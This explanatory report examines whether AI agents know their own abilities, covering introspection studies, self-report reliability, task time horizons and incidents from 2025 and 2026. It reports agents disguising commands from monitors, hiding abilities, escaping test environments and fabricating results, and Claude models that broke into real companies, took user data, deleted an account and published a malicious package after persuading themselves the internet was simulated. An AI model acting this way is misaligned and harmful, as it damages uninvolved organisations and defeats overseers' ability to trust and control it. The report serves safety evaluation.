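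None of these studies compares models with people on long programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues say such a comparison would cost much more than a trivia test. They add that most people are poorly calibrated while a few are very well calibrated, and suggest that comparing models with those few would be especially informative. Gillen's argument assumes that an agent will learn from its mistakes about as well as a person, so it depends a good deal on which people he means.

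## Introspection and the trustworthiness of self-reports

If an AI model could learn about its own abilities by introspection, the easiest way to find out whether it could break into a certain kind of server would be to ask it. An overconfident model could still have private information about which tasks it can do, even if it set all its estimates too high. To show that it has such information, the model would have to report something about its abilities that an observer with the same record of its behaviour would miss.

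Philosophers use the term privileged access for the advantage a person has over others in knowing their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. A person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to judge from the person's face or words.

### Predicting oneself better than an observer can

A model can make true statements about itself without having privileged access to itself. For example, it may have learned that it is bad at three-digit multiplication from the many corrections of its answers in its training data, and another model trained on the same data could reach the same conclusion. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that excludes this explanation. They trained two models on the same record of the first one's behaviour, then asked both to predict the first model's behaviour on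 new sets of questions. If the first model predicts itself better, it is probably using information that the record lacks. The result also has to hold with the roles reversed, because the first model might simply be better at prediction.

The questions were hypothetical, and the model had to answer them without reasoning in writing. For example, it might have to say what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete a given sentence.

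| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, using data that included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

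They suggest that the models simulate themselves. To find the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting something about a long response, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Even on short answers, a model did not always predict its own behavior better than another model did. When the task was to predict whether Llama would give in to a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

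Self-simulation would do little to help an agent predict whether it can do a long job. The agent can't simulate three days of work in the moment before it answers. Even a perfect simulation of itself would only show what it would do, and whether that works also depends on things outside the agent, such as the server it is attacking or the program it is repairing.

The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o also has a weakness. A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the other model was trained differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity by including very similar models, such as ones that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked 21 models with public weights which sentences were grammatical, then compared the answers with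 the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, and before such training GPT-4o did barely better than guessing. Training might bring out an ability that a model already has, or it might create a new one for that task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), in which researchers trained models to report simple internal signals, leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

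A model may also learn to describe its habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. According to Song and colleagues, the models could then state the habit, for example "The code I write is insecure". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, mention a similar result for models trained to take risks. Such a report could be useful to a safety team, but it describes a tendency rather than an ability. A model that knows it writes insecure code may not know whether it could exploit the same flaws in someone else's code.

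### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report what is happening inside them at a given moment. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, and some patterns in them correspond to concepts. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry", to a Claude model's activations. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

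Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But when the prompt only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

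These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half the trials include an injection, and the model answers "no" whenever it fails to identify one. After a "no", the chance of an injection is still 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and says models often embellish their reports with details that nobody can verify.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel doubted that the models were detecting an injection and thought they might only have noticed that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Claude's results in the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials. The models could not tell the two kinds of trial apart even when "the prompt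 was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Lederman and Mahowald likewise argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify the concept.

The criticism applies less clearly to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test in the same way because they had no access to its activations. Opus 4.1 also had to name the right concept to succeed, which it could not do from a vague sense of oddness. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test cannot establish introspection in their strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own state as a state, but they do not conclude that models lack introspection. A simple alarm that goes off when some internal number gets too large could report injections correctly without representing its own state in this way.

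*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, examined where such reports come from. It identified activation patterns, collectively called the J-space, that make a model more likely to say a particular word later. In one experiment, Claude silently chose a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Its report therefore depended on the internal pattern and was not just a plausible guess about what a model would choose.

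But according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space accounts for under 10% of Claude's internal activity and contains only a few dozen concepts at a time. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

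If an agent's technical skills work in the same way, it could report the contents of its J-space faithfully and still be wrong about what it can do. Nobody has shown this for hacking or programming. But multi-step reasoning, which long tasks require, depends heavily on the J-space, so an agent might be able to report a good deal about its plan but much less about the practised skills it relies on.

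Better access to its momentary states could still improve an agent's self-assessment during a task. An agent that could tell when it was guessing would have a reason to lower its estimate of its own ability. This would not help it estimate that ability before it started, when it had not yet guessed anything.

### Do models have private knowledge of their abilities?

Two groups have tested whether a model has an advantage over other models in predicting which questions it will answer correctly. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own success on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to predict Llama's. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

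Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have done about as well. Stronger evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models, including Llama 3 70B. When both were given Llama's answers, the small model's AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. This shows that another model trained on records of past performance can judge Llama's answers much better than Llama does without such training. Because Llama was not trained the same way, the result does not prove that it lacked private knowledge.

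Private knowledge could be hard to detect in such tests because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate this knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations as it finished reading the question. They trained other classifiers to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activations usually gave no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

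On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the target model's own activations gave better predictions than the outside classifiers, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier's score and a perfect score. They had no advantage in mathematics, and the outside classifiers did better on one set of school-level problems.

Ashuach and colleagues think the difference comes from memory. Whether a model has stored a particular fact is specific to that model, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure, which any capable model can assess. By the same reasoning, an agent might have some private information about whether it remembers the commands for an obscure database, but little about whether a fifty-step plan will work. This extrapolates from a study of small models and short questions that did not cover programming.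 The classifiers also read the information directly from the activations, whereas a model would have to access it and put it into words.

The best evidence on ability suggests that a model has little information about its own chances of success that another model could not learn from the first model's track record. Two recent surveys reach similar conclusions about introspection more generally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers it possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but unreliable.

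### Three ways a self-report can be false

Suppose a company asks its model whether the model can take control of a power station's network, and the model wrongly answers no. The model may have lacked an accurate estimate of its ability, it may have misreported an accurate estimate, or its answer may have been correct for a different set-up from the one that matters.

If the model didn't know its own abilities, the company can discover this by comparing many of the model's predictions with its results. The experiments on overconfidence used this method. It works only for tasks that testers can safely let the model attempt, so for a power station they would have to build a realistic copy of the network. They would also have to try hard to draw out the model's best performance, or they could misjudge its abilities as the model did.

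Comparing a model's self-report with its results cannot show whether a false answer was dishonest. Testers also need evidence of what the model knew when it answered. Anthropic looked for such evidence in models it had trained to sabotage code. When one of these models handled ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", even when the output looked unremarkable. The J-space of an unmodified model contained no similar words. This is encouraging, although the researchers knew in advance which model to suspect, and the method mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary. It also would not detect an honest mistake, because a model that sincerely believes it can't attack the power station is not concealing anything.

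A model can also make a false statement without lying. According to *Masked by Consensus*, earlier research found that a model's activations can encode the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used a hint planted in a question but mentioned it in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Evidence that a model contains some information therefore doesn't show that it could have reported that information and chose not to.

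The third kind of false report can come from a model that is honest and well calibrated. A model that has a 2% chance of finding a way into the network is right to say that it probably can't. If somebody runs 200 copies and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Copies can also help each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in 2026 in which agents shared their findings and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Better tools or a more skilful prompt can also make an old answer false.

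The remedy is to specify the set-up in the question and then test that set-up. Looking inside the model would reveal nothing wrong, and testing a single copy would seem to confirm its answer. A company that relied on any one of these checks could miss the other two problems.

### How much a self-report is worth

The value of a self-report depends on how often the model would make the same claim when the claim is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can do 22% of the tasks in some dangerous area, and that it says "I can" for 95% of the tasks it can do and 80% of those it cannot. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would say "I can" for 209 that it can do and 624 that it cannot, so only about 25% of those answers would be true.

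| | Says "I can" | Says "I cannot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do | 209 | 11 | 220 |
| Tasks it cannot do | 624 | 156 | 780 |
| Total | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |

The chance that the model can do a given task is 22%. If the model says it can, the chance rises only to 209/833, or about 25%, because it says this about nearly every task.

Asking more copies of the same model may add little, because they tend to make the same errors. If ten copies all said "I can" and their answers were independent, the chance would rise to about 61%, but if the copies always agree, it stays at 25%.

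An answer of "I cannot" is more informative. It lowers the chance that the model can do the task from 22% to 11/167, or about 7%, because this model seldom gives that answer and is usually right when it does. A company with little time might reasonably test the other tasks first. But if it never tested the "I cannot" tasks, it would miss 11 of the 220 dangerous abilities.

These figures are for an honest model. Suppose the model starts to hide half of its dangerous abilities, but its answers about tasks it cannot do stay the same. It now says "I cannot" for 110 tasks it can do and 156 it can't, so after an "I cannot" the chance that it can do the task is 110/266, or about 41%. An evaluator using the old rates would put the chance at 7%. Before the model answers, the chance is 22%, so "I cannot" is now evidence that it has the ability, and "I can", which lowers the chance to 15%, is slight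 evidence that it does not.

Error rates for self-reports must be measured in situations where the model had the same reasons to lie as in the case being judged. A model that reports honestly on its cooking advice or chess may answer differently when the truth could delay its release. Even honest answers may add little to a good record of past performance. If an outside predictor has used that record to estimate the model's chance of success at a particular task, the self-report helps only to the extent that it contains information the predictor missed.

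### Models as judges of other models

People already rely on models to assess what other models have done, often because there is too much material for people to read. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behavior, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' work to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

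METR's automated classifier was especially bad at distinguishing messages about tricking the scorer directly from messages about tampering with logs, so METR combined the two categories. METR also warns that some of its counts may be imprecise. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of those evaluated. All the disguises METR saw were small in scale, but a judge that reads only the transcript could be deceived even if it reads the transcript correctly.

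When misconduct is rare, many of a judge's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose a judge flags 95% of the transcripts that contain misconduct and 5% of those that do not, and that 7% of 1,300 transcripts contain it. The judge will correctly flag about 86 transcripts and wrongly flag about 60, so around 41% of its flags will be false. These error rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for rare behaviour. Such a judge is useful for deciding where to look, because a person can read 146 transcripts more easily than 1,300, but it is much less useful for producing a final count.

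A model's judgement is easier to trust when people already know the right answer. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide which responses from Claude models counted as introspection. Since the experimenters had chosen the injected concept, the judge mainly had to check whether the response reported the injection before correctly naming the concept. It did not have to decide whether the model had felt the thought as "overly intense", as one response claimed.

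An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do probably loses little by asking a second model instead, at least if the second model has a good record to learn from. The second model may also have less reason to hide a dangerous ability. But it may make the same errors as the first, as the three companies' models that Kaddour and colleagues compared mostly did.

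## Whether serious harm requires the agent to plan far ahead

Some people who doubt that flawed agents are dangerous point to the agents' lack of persistence rather than their poor self-knowledge. They think a catastrophe requires a long plan whose steps depend on each other, so an agent that loses track of its plan after a few hours can't cause one. On this view, the agent would fail whether or not it overrated its abilities.

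Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the plan. The plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the agent believes that each step is 99% reliable, it expects to succeed 82% of the time.

| Steps in the plan | Actual chance of success | Chance the agent expects | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
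| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 53 points |

An error of four points on a single step would be hard to notice, but it makes the agent badly misjudge a 20-step plan. Such an agent will often begin long plans that it can't finish, and half of these plans will fail by the fourteenth step. This supports the view that flawed agents reveal their flaws early.

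How much protection that gives depends on when the damage happens. If the agent does its damage at step 6 of 20, it gets that far about 74% of the time, and later failures don't prevent the harm. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step. If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its failures, each step is effectively 99.5% reliable, and the chance of finishing all 20 rises from 36% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports that AI models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Both changes weaken the argument from persistence.

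### How long a task agents can complete

METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing them, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it, which is usually much less. Agents also forecast their own working time poorly.

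In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, though Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Estimates of long horizons also depend more on the choice of statistical method. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

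METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand but fits the earlier trend.

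A 50% chance of success is poor odds for an agent that gets only one try. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of a task:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

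With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why an agent that can often do two days of work might still be too unreliable for a plan that must not go wrong.

Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. By October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes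 that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do.

Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are skilled but new to the task, like freshly hired contractors, while OpenAI's estimates concern work inside the company. The tasks differ as well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake.

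Which figure is the better guide depends on the kind of harm. Breaking into a server resembles METR's tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity, because the goal is clear and the attacker can see whether the attempt worked. But mistakes on a real network may set the attacker back, and METR's figures probably overstate how well an agent would do against a well-guarded one.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its older suite, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure lowers the model's time horizon. That seems the wrong direction for an assessment of harm, because an intruder needs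 the same ability to get at hidden files.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The most direct evidence on long attacks comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten, according to the news site Tokenfeed. The later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed.

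If the 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, three successes in ten would imply that each step was about 96.3% reliable, and six in ten about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the success rate, so any protection that comes from agents losing track of long tasks depends on a few percentage points of reliability per step. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the versions could also be luck.

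AISI cautioned that the model was "explicitly directed" to attack and given network access to do so, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The result is strong evidence that a model can carry out a long attack when somebody orders it to, but much weaker evidence that a model would think of the attack, choose the company, and decide what to do with the network afterwards.

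### Making a plan and keeping to it

A person who gives an agent a long task has already done much of the planning. The agent receives a goal, usually a description of the result, and often a way to check it. An agent with its own plan has to choose the goal, decide what counts as progress when nobody will assess the result, remember the goal after an interruption or in a new conversation, and recognise when the plan no longer makes sense.

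The difference is one of degree. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which requires planning along the way. But the person who set the task decided that the system was worth fixing.

The evidence suggests that agents are worse at the work a task-setter usually does. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports from MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. OpenAI's agents also still struggle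 with research judgement and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

This is the best argument that present agents could not carry out a takeover. Nobody can write an automatic test for whether a government will give in, or whether investigators are getting close. But for many kinds of serious harm, it is easy to check whether the harm has been done. An agent can find out whether a database is gone about as easily as whether a program runs, so weak judgement about open-ended questions would do little to stop it from deleting one.

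METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents somewhere between these cases. METR studied the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents there "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents acted against their users' intentions by escaping test environments, making up results or trying to hide what they had done.

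Starting a rogue deployment is mostly a technical problem. To keep it going, the agents would also have to judge which activities would attract attention and when to stop. An agent can have the technical skill and still make these decisions badly. The 44 incidents can't show how common that combination is, because they include only the ones people found and would miss agents that hid their activity well.

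### What can stand in for the agent's own planning

An agent that can't plan far ahead may still cause serious harm if it has help. A person can divide the work, software can keep the agent going, or many copies can try at once, and each of these makes up for a different limitation.

A person who divides the work supplies the goal, orders the steps, and keeps track of progress. This person can also take over much of the self-assessment by giving the agent only jobs it usually does well and checking each result before moving on. In a 20-step plan where the agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, if the person catches every failure and the agent gets one independent second try, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole plan about 95% of the time. The agent doesn't need to know that there is a plan. The people behind an espionage campaign in 2025 divided up work for Claude in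 roughly this way.

AI research is a peaceful example of how much this arrangement can achieve. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Yet people still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If agents can substantially speed up a years-long project without being in charge of it, they could presumably do the same for a criminal one.

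Software called a scaffold can give an agent memory and persistence by keeping notes and retrying. It passes the model's commands to its tools, returns the results, and prompts it for the next action. It can also save a list of what the agent has tried. METR uses scaffolds in its measurements, so a published time horizon describes a model together with its scaffold.

A scaffold can replace self-assessment when there is a clear test of success. An agent that tries one password after another until one works doesn't need to estimate its chances. But the scaffold doesn't show whether the plan is any good, and retrying doesn't help with a step that the agent will never get right. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where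 more attempts would help.

More money may not help much either. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made much faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and that two others made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. People seem to have been better at finding the next idea. Persistence did not set them apart, since they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

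**Many copies working in parallel** can make up for poor choices and poor self-assessment. A thousand agents can try a thousand targets and find out which are vulnerable, so they don't have to pick a promising one in advance as a single agent would.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. The same is true of a thousand one-hour break-ins at a thousand small firms. The total damage could be enormous even though no agent had to plan for more than an hour, so a short time horizon offers no protection against harm that can be divided into short, separate tasks.

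Extra copies of an agent are less useful when the work can't be divided among them. Suppose a plan depends on one hard step, and agents on average have a 50% chance of completing it. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten copies will almost certainly succeed. But suppose the step is equally likely to be one the model always gets right, one it never gets right, or one it gets right half the time, much as METR found with GPT-5. One copy still has a 50% chance, but ten copies have only about a 67% chance, because they all fail if the model can't do the step.

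Copies also need someone or something to coordinate them. METR's older tasks did not test this because none involved other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did coordinate, and carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

### Novices in the laboratory

Help can also fall short when the helper lacks the skill to use what the model knows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could also be used to make a biological weapon. Leading models had already outperformed experts in written tests on planning and troubleshooting experiments. Most earlier hands-on studies were brief or had at most ten participants.

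Access to language models' written knowledge did not raise the completion rate in the trial, which had 153 participants. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people and five if the groups were about equal in size.

In this trial, the novices did the physical work and the model gave advice, which is nearly the reverse of a hacker directing an agent. The novices still had to know what to ask, carry out the advice, and notice when something had gone wrong. A person can provide planning and judgement in place of an agent only if the person has some ability to plan and judge. An agent that relied on unskilled people for physical work would face the same limit.

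The result does not show that models are useless for this purpose, because with so few successes the figures are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to nearly a doubling of it. The models also date from mid-2025, when GPT-5's 50% time horizon on software tasks was a little over two hours. Later models may explain things better or ask the person they are advising better questions. But longer horizons on software tasks do not show that later models would do so, because a biologist may wait days to learn that a culture has failed, while a hacker usually learns within seconds that a command has failed.

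## What agents believed in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while taking security tests. The models' written reasoning contained serious mistakes, but most were about where the models were or what they were allowed to do, not how good they were at hacking.

A false belief explains an incident only if the agent would have acted differently without it. Anthropic later gathered some direct evidence on this for the Claude incidents by replaying parts of the runs with altered information and recording what the models did.

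### Six runs that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that the company found among the 141,006 it reviewed. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information called the flag. The prompt described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

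The models got in by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This counts against the expectation that flawed agents will expose themselves early, because the models were making large mistakes for hours and the victims could not see them.

Anthropic first blamed the faulty set-up and the models' belief that everything they met was part of a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it withdrew the claim about belief because it had relied on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and were reckless. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents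 as severe.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, and Anthropic promised it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Indian Express points out that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation. The detailed evidence below comes from Anthropic itself.

### A real company and an imagined permission

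In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, wrote that the website was real, and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same company in three other runs of the test, and in all four it eventually recognised that the system was real.

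The model's mistake was about permission. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model questions. In 89% of its answers the model said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to use the company's system. It thought the most likely explanation was that the organisers of the exercise had an arrangement with the company. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

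The replays support this reading. In unchanged replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to about 67%, as one would expect if the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read from the system without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero. A true belief about permission, unlike one about the target, would therefore probably have prevented most of the harm.

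### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Claude Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package for the fictional company to install. It put the package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software comes from. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's system leaked credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database.

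The run is also good evidence about planning. The model settled on the plan at around action 67 and first published the package at around action 1,400. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number that would let it register an account, and tried to get money to pay for one. Someone else had set the goal, but the model chose this way of reaching it and kept to the plan without help, even after its software had condensed the earlier part of the run into a summary.

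Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Anthropic reports that the model took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

The model could recognise real systems. Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. When questioned shortly after it chose the plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. If it had simply been ignorant, it should have acknowledged this more often as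 the evidence built up.

Weaker evidence suggests that the model did not fully believe what it wrote. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

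### Would the truth have stopped it?

Whether an accurate belief would have stopped Mythos 5 depends on how firmly the model held it. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued acting outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the new signs. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

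An agent does not need to be sure that a target is real to have a good reason to leave it alone. At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Let B be the value it places on getting the flag and H the harm it sees in attacking a real company. Even if the attack were certain to produce the flag, it would be worth making only if

B > 0.05 × H

so H could be at most 20 times B. An agent that goes ahead at 5% therefore either gives little weight to the harm or doesn't really mean the 5%. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful. In similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time, and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

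A better-calibrated model might also have thought that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias its models towards that conclusion when they are uncertain. Suppose, hypothetically, that 999 in every 1,000 environments a model has met were simulated, and that what it sees now is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real are then 100 to 999, or about 9%. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore be on the real internet and still doubt it. Whether it did harm would depend on whether a 9% chance of attacking a real company was enough to stop it.

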